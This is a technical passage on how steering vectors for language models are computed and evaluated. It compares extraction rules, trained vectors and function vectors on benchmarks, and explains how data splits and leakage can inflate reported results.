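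average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

The choice of v affects only the last term, which is zero when v is the mean difference. In the example with (1, 5) and (1, −5), the average squared distance is 25 for the mean difference (1, 0) and 27 for the component (0, 1).

The proof holds for any pairs with finite averages, but whether it matters for steering depends on whether squared distance is a useful quantity to minimise. Squared distance treats all directions alike, but the later layers may react strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another, so the vector that best matches the activations may not be the one that best changes the text.

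Im and Li therefore also used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours to compare the rules on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They added each vector to the residual stream at layer 13, chose its multiplier using validation questions and scored it on separate test questions. The accuracies below are the percentages of questions on which the model chose the answer that shows the behaviour.

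| Behaviour | Mean difference | First component of differences | First component of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90 | 68 | 62 | 82 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 64 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 66 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 58 | 44 |
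| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 56 | 54 |

The mean difference performed best on all seven, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. Im and Li tested the layers with the mean difference, and the other vectors may work best at a different layer. They also tried the same six multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, on vectors of very different lengths. The principal components had length one, the classifier's vector had a length equal to the standard deviation along its direction, and the mean difference kept its natural length.

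On corrigibility, the classifier's vector pointed in much the same direction as the mean difference but was far shorter, and Im and Li attribute its smaller effect to this difference in length. A larger multiplier might have closed much of the gap. The components may also have been too short. On refusal, accuracy was 64% whether the researchers added or subtracted the first component of the differences, so either its direction was irrelevant to refusal or the vector was too short to have an effect.

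The results on free-form answers were more mixed. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding the vector with those after subtracting it. The mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The classifier had the larger average effect across all seven, at 1.65 points against 1.09 for the mean difference. This was mainly because of corrigibility, where the classifier's effect was 7.58 points and the mean difference's was 2.28.

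The mean difference also lowered the average probability of the intended answer on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. The probability fell for all seven behaviours, by 53 percentage points for survival instinct, whereas the classifier's vector raised it for all seven. The theorem only covers moving negative activations to the positive side, and steering may push activations that are already on that side too far.

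### Detecting a concept and producing it

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues make the lengths more comparable by scaling the vectors below to length one and choosing the strength for each concept from 14 values. They use half of the test instructions to choose the strength and the other half for scoring. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, a language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The figures are averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

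| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the mean difference does but steers less than half as well, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. The mean difference again steers better than the components and the probe, but much worse than a simple request in the prompt.

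Other studies found less difference between the rules. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences with first principal components for several traits. The two vectors often pointed in different directions, but their effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.54 and the effects differed by 0.19 standard deviations. The paper concludes that many directions can produce the same behaviour. However, two vectors that do almost nothing would also have similar effects, so this test can't show that either rule works well. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found that four ways of constructing a vector performed similarly.

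### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = σ(aW_enc + b_enc), â = zW_dec + b_dec

Here, σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Training makes â resemble a while keeping most of the numbers in z at zero. Each number in z is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is a direction that researchers can use as a steering vector. Training needs a lot of unlabelled text, but one autoencoder supplies thousands of directions for a layer. After that, researchers need data only to find the right feature.

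Finding the right feature is difficult. Wu and colleagues used features with automatically written descriptions, which scored 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. When they instead chose the feature that best separated their labelled examples, detection rose to 0.917 but steering fell slightly to 0.157.

Steering with a feature does not always produce the kind of text that the feature detects. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. One feature responds to the month in dates such as "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, which usually come next.

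Their solution is to steer with 50,000 different vectors, record which features appear in the resulting texts and fit a linear map from vector to effect. They use this map to compute a vector that should raise the desired feature while avoiding side effects common to most vectors. On nine topics, with each vector at its best strength, the product of the ratings for behaviour and coherence averaged 0.13 for the feature's own direction, 0.22 for the mean difference and 0.36 for the new vector. This method requires far more computation than a mean difference, although the same map works for every feature in the layer.

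Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) used labelled data to improve the choice of features. They matched features to the topic tags users had given Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of whether they influenced the output. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature. For tags from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, but below prompting.

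This shows that some features steer well, but not that a researcher can find one for any given topic, because the procedure discards topics without a good match. These topics may also have been easier than AxBench's, since prompting scored higher on them.

### Training the vector on the desired text

Researchers can also treat the vector as something to train. They leave the model's weights fixed and use gradient descent to find the v that makes a set of desired responses most probable. For a prompt x and a response y₁, y₂, …, the loss is

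L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h + αv)

where h + αv means that the model runs with the vector added. This rule needs written responses that show the behaviour, but no negative examples. It costs more than extraction because every training step has to run the model and then work backwards through its layers to compute the gradient.

In the first AxBench results, Wu and colleagues' trained vector scored only 0.026 on average, below every extracted vector. A more elaborate version scored 0.543. They trained it for detection and steering together, and its strength depended on the input.

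*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of the plain version to keeping α at 1 during training. An earlier remedy was to draw α at random during training and choose the best value afterwards, which requires hundreds of sampled responses for each vector. Bao and colleagues instead train α together with v.

Their method needs suitable starting values and step sizes for α and v. Let n be the number of entries in an activation. If the entries of v start at a size of about 1/√n, α has to start at about √n to make the entries of αv about as large as those of the activation. For n = 2,304, α would start at about 48, far from the fixed value of 1. The step sizes have to be proportional to √n for α and to 1/√n for v so that both keep learning. The theory doesn't determine the constant factors, so the researchers tune them on three concepts before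 training the vectors for all the others.

They also tried adding the vector only at a few tokens of the prompt, such as the first two and the last two, and not while the model writes its answer. Each vector was trained on 72 responses.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Trained, α fixed at 1 during training | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Trained, α drawn at random and chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 |
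| Trained together with α | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| Trained together with α, added at a few prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |

Varying the steering strength α during training accounts for most of the improvement. Training α jointly improves the score less, but it removes the need to search for a strength for each new vector.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* trains an adapter on 400 instructions for 200 steps and compares it with extracted steering vectors. The adapter has one vector per layer, added at every token. It scores 0.68 and the extracted vectors score 0.17, averaged over nine behaviours and 18 models. The extracted vectors are mean differences, first principal components and a vector computed from examples in the prompt, each added at one layer or at all layers.

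The gap between the best extracted vector and the trained one depends on the behaviour. They score 0.88 and 0.89 respectively for answering in bullet points, 0.01 and 0.43 for answering in French, and 0.07 and 0.99 for copying the input.

One possible reason is that only a limited range of vectors works. Across the nine behaviours, a trained vector typically kept at least 90% of its effect when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, and when rotated by up to 34 degrees. At 50 degrees, it lost half its effect. An extracted vector can easily fall outside this range, and the researchers tried only five strengths for each one. Training also sets the length separately in every layer.

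The measure may favour training too. For French, bullet points and the two personas in the set, it scores overlap with reference answers, and the vector is trained to reproduce answers of this kind. But the gap remained on AxBench, where a language model judged the text for 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. The trained vectors scored 0.867, compared with 0.207 for the best extracted ones. With the extracted vectors, the answers followed the instruction more closely but rarely included the concept. The extracted vectors scored above zero on at most 132 concepts, compared with 435 for the trained vectors.

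### What training can overfit to

A mean difference contains only what differs on average between the two sets of examples. A trained vector can learn anything that makes the desired responses more probable, including their length, opening words and style. In Bao and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses, so a vector trained on one concept may also learn to imitate GPT-4o-mini. If all 72 responses started with the same phrase, the vector would probably learn that too.

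Contrast pairs can reduce this problem in training, as they do in extraction. Bao and colleagues also trained vectors to prefer a response with the concept over a neutral response to the same instruction. GPT-4o-mini wrote both responses, so its general style doesn't favor either one. Training on these pairs requires a second set of responses, but it raised the score for vectors added at a few prompt tokens from 0.758 to 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.859 to 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B.

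The model's existing abilities limit what a constant vector can learn. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* trained vectors to classify lists of invented words by six rules, each with three possible answers. On new lists, the vectors scored between 0.70 and 1.00 for rules based on the first letter or the number of words. They stayed near chance for rules that required counting letters or vowels, even with 10,000 training examples. A linear classifier could predict the answer from the unsteered model's activations for every rule that the vectors learned, and for none of the others.

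This makes it unlikely that a vector will learn an entirely new skill from a benchmark's training questions. It is more likely to pick up their format and style, because the model already represents those. Trained vectors can also store some arbitrary details. They scored 0.86 on a table that assigned made-up answers to words, so test items and near-copies have to stay out of the training set.

Training α on the same examples fits the strength to them too. Bao and colleagues trained on short, ordinary instructions and then tested the vectors on arithmetic problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the vector added at a few prompt tokens scored 0.36 for steering on these problems, less than half its score on ordinary instructions. On Qwen2.5-32B, it kept its full score of about 1.04. Vectors added at every token kept more of their effect on the two Gemma models, but they lowered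 accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points across the three models, compared with 18 to 29 points for vectors added at a few prompt tokens. Asking for the concept in the prompt lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points, so part of the loss comes from having to mention an unrelated concept while solving a problem.

The rules also differ in how much separate data they need. A mean difference has no learning rate or stopping point, so a development set is needed only to choose the layer, the strength and perhaps the token. A trained vector has more settings, and these also have to be chosen on a development set, because the loss on the training responses can keep falling while the effect on new prompts gets worse. Bao and colleagues reduce this tuning by choosing the settings once on a few concepts and reusing them for the rest.

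## Computing the direction on the target task

Matched extraction computes the steering vector from examples of the target task. The vector can then capture features that general data lack, such as the answer format a benchmark expects, but it can also capture the benchmark's flaws.

### A shared part and a dataset-specific part

Suppose several datasets contain examples of the same behaviour. The vector from dataset D is then

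v_D = c + b_D

where c is now the part common to all the datasets and b_D is the part that comes from D alone. An accidental difference that runs through all of D's pairs, such as answer length, belongs to b_D. If the score on a target task T changes in proportion to the push, then

change in score on T = α(g_T · c + g_T · b_D)

where g_T is the target's sensitivity. It lists how many points the score gains when each number in the activation rises by one. This is only an illustration under a linear assumption. In a real model the proportion holds at best for small α, since strong steering garbles the text.

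Suppose α = 1 and activations have two components, where the first represents careful reasoning and the second represents ending with a bare number on the last line. The steering vector computed from general data is (2, 0). The vector computed from the benchmark's own examples is (2, 3), because those examples all end with a bare number. The benchmark accepts only answers in that format and has a sensitivity of (2, 1). Another task requires an explanation in prose and has a sensitivity of (2, −1).

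| Source of the vector | Change on the benchmark | Change on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| General data, (2, 0) | +4 | +4 |
| Benchmark data, (2, 3) | +7 | +1 |

The three extra points are a real gain for anyone who needs answers in the benchmark's format. But if the second number instead represented a preference for the letter A, in a benchmark where A is usually correct, three of the seven points would have nothing to do with reasoning. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so only a test on other data can distinguish them.

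*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) trains two vectors for models that answer questions about images. The "context vector" alone increased the share of prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer as the most likely of the possible answers, by 10 percentage points on the VQAv2 question set and 14 on OK-VQA. Yet the model wrote the correct answer on only 0.3% of VQAv2 prompts and 10.5% of OK-VQA prompts, because its most likely next token usually wasn't an answer at all. Most of the improvement appeared in the model's output only when the researchers also added a "readout vector", which made the model produce an answer. A vector that doesn't make the model produce an answer can therefore look useless on a benchmark even if it improves the model's choice among possible answers.

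A direction computed on the target task can be misleading, as *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, even for "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. Nearly all the wrong answers were on questions whose correct label is "contradiction", so the direction also encodes the correct label.

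Adding this vector only to the types of question the model had failed raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. On questions the model already handled, where the correct label is "entailment", the vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now often answered "contradiction". A vector from the first principal component lowered it to 44.2%. In Qwen-3.5-9B, however, the vector raised accuracy on the entailment questions from 45.2% to 74.2%, so whether the side effect helps or hurts depends on the model.

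The dataset-specific part can also be small. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) computed a vector for shorter reasoning from 50 pairs in each of two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH500. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each worked nearly as well on the other dataset as on its own. If the dataset-specific parts have the same length and are perpendicular to each other and to c, a similarity of 0.92 means that each is about 0.3 times as long as c. Some of that difference may be noise from the small samples. But both datasets contain maths problems, so c may include features of mathematical text as well as brevity.

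Similar vectors don't guarantee similar effects, because the effect also depends on g_T. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found that in Gemma-3 12B the effect depended mainly on the setting where researchers applied the vector, and less on the setting where they computed it. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, but steering had no effect. If the target hardly responds to a behaviour's direction, computing the vector from better-matched examples can't help much.

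### A vector for each test input

The closest possible match is a vector computed from the test input itself. *FineSteer* (2026) calls such a vector query-specific, as opposed to a global vector, which is the same for every input. Besides c and b_D, the query-specific vector contains whatever is specific to that input, which averaging over inputs would remove.

Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors are of this kind. For models that take audio input, *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) runs each input once with its sound and once with silence, then adds the difference to the activation at the final layer, which strengthens the sound's contribution.

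In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) compared steering vectors computed for each input with shared ones in four audio-language models, which answer spoken questions. They wanted to improve on chain-of-thought prompting, which adds a short cue to reason step by step. Their vector is the activation at the last prompt token with the cue minus the activation without it, taken in up to five of the last layers. They computed it in three ways: from each test question, as an average over 100 maths problems converted to speech, and as an average over the same problems in text.

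The 100 problems came from BeyondAIME, which shares no questions with the tests. The researchers chose α and the number of layers on spoken GSM8K problems, also separate from the tests. They then tested the models on three sets of spoken maths questions and one of spoken science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent over all four.

| Model | Chain-of-thought prompting | Per-input vector | Shared vector from speech | Shared vector from text |
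|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 50.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.9 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 35.9 |
| Average gain | – | +1.9 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

Computing the vector on the test question itself brought no clear advantage. The text vector's lead comes entirely from Audio Flamingo 3. Over the other three models, the average gains are nearly equal, at 1.9, 1.7 and 1.8 points. Even in Audio Flamingo 3, the text vector raised accuracy from 30.4% to 42.9% on elementary maths but lowered it from 27.4% to 20.0% on college maths. The study also had no random-direction control, so we don't know how much of these small gains a random vector of the same size would have produced.

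Per-input vectors were more sensitive to the steering strength α than shared vectors. In Voxtral, the only model in which the researchers tested this, accuracy with per-input vectors peaked at a small α and then dropped quickly, while shared vectors worked over a wider range. Ieong and colleagues suggest that a large α over-amplifies the changes specific to each input. Noise also makes a vector computed from a single example longer, which may contribute to the sensitivity.

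The per-input method needs two extra passes through the model for every question. Self-consistency, which generates three answers and takes the most common one, is a fair comparison because it uses similar compute. Per-input steering scored higher than self-consistency in three of the four models, for instance 55.0% against 50.4% in Voxtral, but lower in Audio Flamingo 3. The shared vectors avoid the extra passes and need little data. In Voxtral, the speech vector kept improving with up to about 40 problems, while the text vector came close to its best result with ten.

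These results differ sharply from those of Zou and colleagues on TruthfulQA, where vectors computed from the questions did far better than a fixed vector computed from general data. This may be because asking a model to reason step by step changes its activations in much the same way for every problem, while the difference between a true and a false answer depends on the question.

### Vectors from demonstrations of the task

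A model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will often continue with "Yellow", even though the prompt doesn't state the rule. This is called in-context learning, and the solved examples are called demonstrations. The demonstrations can also supply a vector, because the activation at the last arrow has to reflect the rule.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, recorded the activation at the arrow that followed the demonstrations and a dummy question such as "Plum". They used a dummy question so that the activation wouldn't depend on the real one. They then gave the model only a new question and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's activation with the recorded one. On 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, this kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor the vector, the models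 reached 10 to 20% accuracy.

The vector can override demonstrations of another task. The researchers gave LLaMA 7B a prompt with examples of picking the last item of a list and inserted the vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from selected attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct demonstrations. They then took prompts with shuffled answers, from which the model can't infer the rule, replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum

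v = Σ āₕ

over the heads h with the largest rises, where āₕ is the average output of head h. Unlike a mean difference, this sum subtracts nothing. The selection of heads takes over the job of excluding material unrelated to the task.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, function vectors built from the ten best of several hundred attention heads raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks such as antonyms and translation into French. Adding the average of the whole activation instead raised it only to 9.5%. GPT-J's function vectors also worked with prompt templates other than the one used to compute them. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers.

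The demonstrations contribute to the vector almost independently. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate vector for each demonstration in a prompt by blocking attention to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector of the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The weights were unequal, and when some demonstrations fitted two rules, as "B → B" fits both copying and capitalising, the heads attended more to those that fitted only one. A few clear demonstrations may therefore affect the vector more than many ambiguous ones.

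Demonstrations from the task can't supply an ability the model lacks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models under matched conditions. Average accuracy rose by 0.25 to 0.41, but accuracy was higher on tasks the model could already partly do without steering (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). The vector for naming a word's category reached an accuracy of 0.902 in base Gemma and 0.085 in base Llama.

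Researchers compute in-context vectors from the differences between paired demonstration texts, such as a rude sentence and its polite version, and add them at every layer and token. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found that function vectors worked better on exact tasks such as naming capitals, while in-context vectors worked better on shifts in tone such as making text less toxic. They tuned the strength and the number of demonstrations for the in-context vectors but not for the function vectors, so the function vectors' lead on exact tasks is more convincing.

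Their test of capitalising a word shows how much the format of the examples can matter. Llama 2 Chat scored 28.8% without steering. It scored 25.9% with an in-context vector computed from bare word pairs, and 66.5% with one computed from pairs in the test's question-and-answer format. The negative examples also changed, so format may not explain the whole gain. With the function vector, the model scored 97.1%.

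The same question-and-answer format made the writing worse in the tone tasks. The in-context vector raised the share of positive continuations of negative reviews from 23.8% to 86.5%, but the text became repetitive. In a similar test, a steered Pythia model responded to a toxic sentence by writing "A:" repeatedly. The dataset-specific part, which had helped the model give short answers, interfered when it needed to write a sentence.

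### Reproducing the effect of demonstrations

If a vector is meant to replace demonstrations, the model's predictions with the vector should match its predictions with the demonstrations. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, turn this into a measure. For each question x they compare the two probability distributions over the possible labels y and average the result:

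d = average over x of Σ P_demo(y|x) log [P_demo(y|x) / P_vector(y|x)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 90% with demonstrations and 70% with the vector, with the rest going to "negative" in each case, the divergence is about 0.12. The formula doesn't use correct labels, so a researcher can compute d on unlabeled questions.

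On four classification benchmarks and two models, Kwon and colleagues drew 20 sets of demonstrations and built vectors from them using four existing methods. Lower values of d were associated with higher accuracy, and most correlations had an absolute value above 0.6. One would expect this on benchmarks where demonstrations make the model accurate.

They then designed a method to make d small. It takes the activation h at the last layer without demonstrations and predicts how demonstrations would change it:

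v(x) = Wh(x)

The matrix W comes from a regression on 256 unlabelled training questions, with 30 labelled demonstrations for each task. The method then produces a different vector for each input without processing the demonstrations again.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% accuracy over eight benchmarks without demonstrations and 82.7% with them. The linear map reached 75.2%. A fixed vector, computed as the mean difference between the activations with and without demonstrations, reached 55.7%, worse than no steering. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the vector has to depend on the question.

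That conclusion holds for the last layer, where a fixed vector adds the same amount to a label's score on every question. It can make "positive" more likely for all reviews, but not for only the good ones. When a fixed vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers can still combine it with the question. Hendel and colleagues' kind of vector averaged 70.8% when inserted at an earlier layer, which Kwon and colleagues chose using 32 labelled examples.

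I2CL, an older method that adds vectors at every layer, beat this method on two of five models when the researchers tuned I2CL on labelled validation data. On GSM8K, where answers are many tokens long, the standard version of this method lowered accuracy from 22.3% to 20.4%. A version fitted and applied at every token of the answer raised accuracy to 28.6%, still far below the 49.7% reached with demonstrations.

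A vector that reproduces the effect of demonstrations also reproduces their failures. Kwon and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to compute vectors for a 7-billion-parameter one, which raised the small model's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.0%. But on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they need, the large model did worse with demonstrations than the small one, and its vectors lowered the small model's accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%. Matching the effect of demonstrations also means copying everything they change, including any preference for a label. The criterion is therefore better suited to finding a substitute for demonstrations that takes less compute than to finding a general direction for a behaviour.

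### The benchmark's training split

For mathematical reasoning, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits MATH500 into 160 problems for computing the vector, 60 for development and 280 for testing. Keeping these sets separate matters because testing a vector on the examples used to compute it artificially inflates its score.

The researchers then test the same vector on competition problems from AMC and AIME, where the gains on MATH500 do not consistently carry over. The formula is consistent with two explanations. The vector's gain may depend on features of MATH500, or the same direction may help less on the competition problems, for instance because the model can't solve them however strongly it is steered. The held-out MATH500 score can't distinguish between these explanations because the held-out problems come from the same distribution as the problems the researchers used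 to compute the vector.

A matched vector can also do better than a prompt instruction on a narrow measure but worse on the task as a whole. In another part of the benchmark, a model has to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. With a vector based on principal components, Qwen3-8B made the right decision 42.0% of the time, slightly more often than with an instruction in the prompt (40.5%). But it succeeded in the follow-up only 16.3% of the time with the vector, compared with 24.5% with the instruction.

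### Unlabelled test inputs and test labels

Computing a vector from test inputs without their correct answers can be legitimate. Ieong and colleagues' per-input vectors use only information that a model would have when answering a real question. A researcher could likewise compute Kwon and colleagues' measure on the test questions and pick the vector with the lowest d.

A researcher who computes the vector on the target task should disclose this, because it changes what the result means. If the vector comes from the whole set of test questions, the score describes a procedure that needs a batch of questions before it can answer any of them. It doesn't show how well a vector fixed in advance would do on a new question. Computing a separate vector for each input avoids that problem, but any comparison of compute should include the extra passes through the model.

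Using the test labels to compute the direction is leakage. If a researcher takes the mean difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers to the test questions, the vector contains information about those answers. The risk is greater for trained vectors, because they can store arbitrary pairs of words and answers.

Labels can also leak through the choice of which questions to steer. Yuan and Vlachos reached 100% accuracy when they added the vector only to types of question for which the correct answer is always "contradiction". A vector that made the model answer "contradiction" to everything would also have scored 100% on those questions. They disclose this selection and use the result only as a best case to test against.

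## Computing the direction beforehand on separate data

Computing a steering vector before running any test questions can keep the test set's answers out of the vector. This takes some planning, because the choice of layer, steering strength or prompt wording can also leak information about the test into the method.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Decide which behaviour to steer and how to measure it. Truthfulness, for example, can mean picking the true answer from a list or writing true answers freely, and a vector may improve only one of these. A researcher who decides afterwards can pick whichever measure improved.
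2. Divide the data into an extraction set, a development set and a test set, and keep all versions of an item in the same part.
3. Compute the vector from the extraction set alone. The same goes for anything else estimated from activations, such as the vector's scale.
4. Choose the layer, the strength and any other settings on the development set.
5. Freeze all of these, along with the prompt template and the scoring method.
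6. Run the steered and unsteered models on the test set once. If the result disappoints and the researcher changes a setting, the test set has become a development set, and the next result needs new questions.

Kaneko and colleagues follow this order closely. For each of their 491 extraction questions from TruthfulQA, they subtract the average sparse code of the incorrect answers from the code of the best answer. They then average these differences over the questions, so every question counts equally, however many incorrect answers it has. Each TruthfulQA category appears in similar proportions in all three parts of the split, and all the methods they compare use the same split.

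At Kaneko and colleagues' main setting, steering raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy on the 163 test questions by 50 percentage points, compared with 43 for the next-best method. An accuracy near 50% on 163 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain a gain of 50. The difference between the methods is less certain because it is only about 11 questions. They check that such differences hold across five training runs, but every run uses the same 163 questions, so the check doesn't account for chance in which questions ended up in the test set.

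Step 2 depends on whether an item is a question or a question–answer pair. TruthfulQA has about seven labelled answers per question, or 5,918 question–answer pairs in all. If a researcher randomly splits these pairs 4 to 1, nearly every answer in the smaller part has answers to the same question in the larger part. Li and colleagues say they split the pairs at random when ranking attention heads. Unless they grouped the answers by question, the probe accuracies behind that ranking are probably somewhat too high.

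TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a single split leaves few for computing the direction or for testing it. Li and colleagues computed a direction on each half and tested it on the other, so that every question served as a test question. This produces two vectors, and the final score combines results from both. If a single search over all the questions sets the number of heads and the steering strength, those settings depend on the test questions, even though each direction is computed without the questions it is tested on.

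### Why a vector looks better on its own examples

Suppose n pairs supply the vector. Write the difference between the two activations in pair i as

zᵢ = Δ + εᵢ

where Δ is what all pairs from this dataset share and εᵢ is noise. The noise averages zero, is independent from pair to pair, and has variance σ² in each of the activation's d numbers. The steering vector is the mean difference, v = Δ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average noise.

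The dot product zᵢ · v, called the projection here, measures how far the vector separates the two halves of pair i. Its average over the extraction pairs is

(1/n) Σ zᵢ · v = v · v = |Δ|² + 2Δ · ε̄ + |ε̄|²

The middle term averages zero. Each of the d components of ε̄ has variance σ²/n, so the last term averages σ²d/n. The expected projection on the vector's own pairs is therefore |Δ|² + σ²d/n. The noise in a new pair is independent of v, so the expected projection on a new pair is only |Δ|².

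If |Δ|² = 1, σ² = 0.01 and d = 4,096, a common activation size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then the excess with 40 pairs is 0.01 × 4,096 / 40 = 1.02. The vector therefore seems to separate its own pairs about twice as far as new ones. With 1,000 pairs, the excess is 0.04. The same noise term makes vectors from small sets longer.

Evaluating a vector on the same pairs used to compute it can make even pure noise look perfect. If Δ were zero and the noise normally distributed, the projections of 40 extraction pairs would cluster around 1.02 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The vector would order the two items correctly in all 40 pairs, but in only about half of new pairs.

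The formula describes the separation of recorded activations and does not estimate how much better the steered model would behave on reused questions. With n questions, each contributes only 1/n of a mean difference, so the vector contains little information about any single answer, and most of the noise may have little effect on the later layers. Reusing questions is riskier with probes and trained vectors, which can fit individual examples much more closely.

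### Degrees of separation

Using new questions from the same benchmark removes the excess, but the questions still come from the same distribution. Researchers can also separate the extraction set from the test set in other ways.

| What differs | Example | What the two sets may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Kaneko and colleagues use different TruthfulQA questions | Categories, phrasing, answer format |
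| Template | *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reassigns the answer letters | Subject matter and labels |
| Source dataset | Pham and colleagues test on a separate collection of harmful requests | The definition of the behaviour, or borrowed items |
| Task | Ieong and colleagues apply a vector from maths problems to science questions | A general habit, such as reasoning step by step |

A study can change the template but keep the questions used to compute the vector. This tests whether the vector depends on the format, but not whether it works on new questions.

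Δ is again the sum of the shared part c and the dataset-specific part b_D. If the dataset-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to c, the expected projection is |c|² + |b_D|² on new pairs from the same dataset and |c|² on pairs from another dataset. Suppose |c|² is 0.7 and |b_D|² is 0.3, with the same noise as before.

| Pairs used for scoring | Expected projection, n = 40 | Expected projection, n = 1,000 |
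|---|---|---|
| The extraction pairs | 2.02 | 1.04 |
| New pairs from the same dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs from another dataset | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Collecting more pairs brings the first row close to the second but doesn't narrow the gap between the second and the third. Kaneko and colleagues' large gain on TruthfulQA has this limitation, and they say their evaluation doesn't establish robustness when the distribution changes.

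### Checking for overlap

Two datasets with different names may not be separate, because one may include items from the other, or the same language model may have generated both. A search for exact copies misses reworded items, so some researchers also compare the items' meanings.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (*PERSONA*, 2026) computed ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, such as outgoing versus solitary. For each end, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 questions, 20 for extraction and 20 for validation. The researchers then tested combinations of the vectors on 800 dialogue scenarios of their own, in which a character has to react to changing situations.

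To check for overlap, they compared each of the 400 questions with each of the 800 scenarios using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. The average similarity was 0.08 and the highest was 0.21, well below the 0.5 to 0.6 they give as the usual threshold for similar texts. This is good evidence that no scenario is a reworded extraction question.

The check is limited because it compares only the questions, while Feng and colleagues computed the vectors by averaging activations over the answers that the model wrote under opposing instructions. Two sets of texts can also differ in topic but share a feature that affects the vector, such as a first-person voice. Comparing the activations on both sets, or at least the answers, would better reflect what the vector contains.

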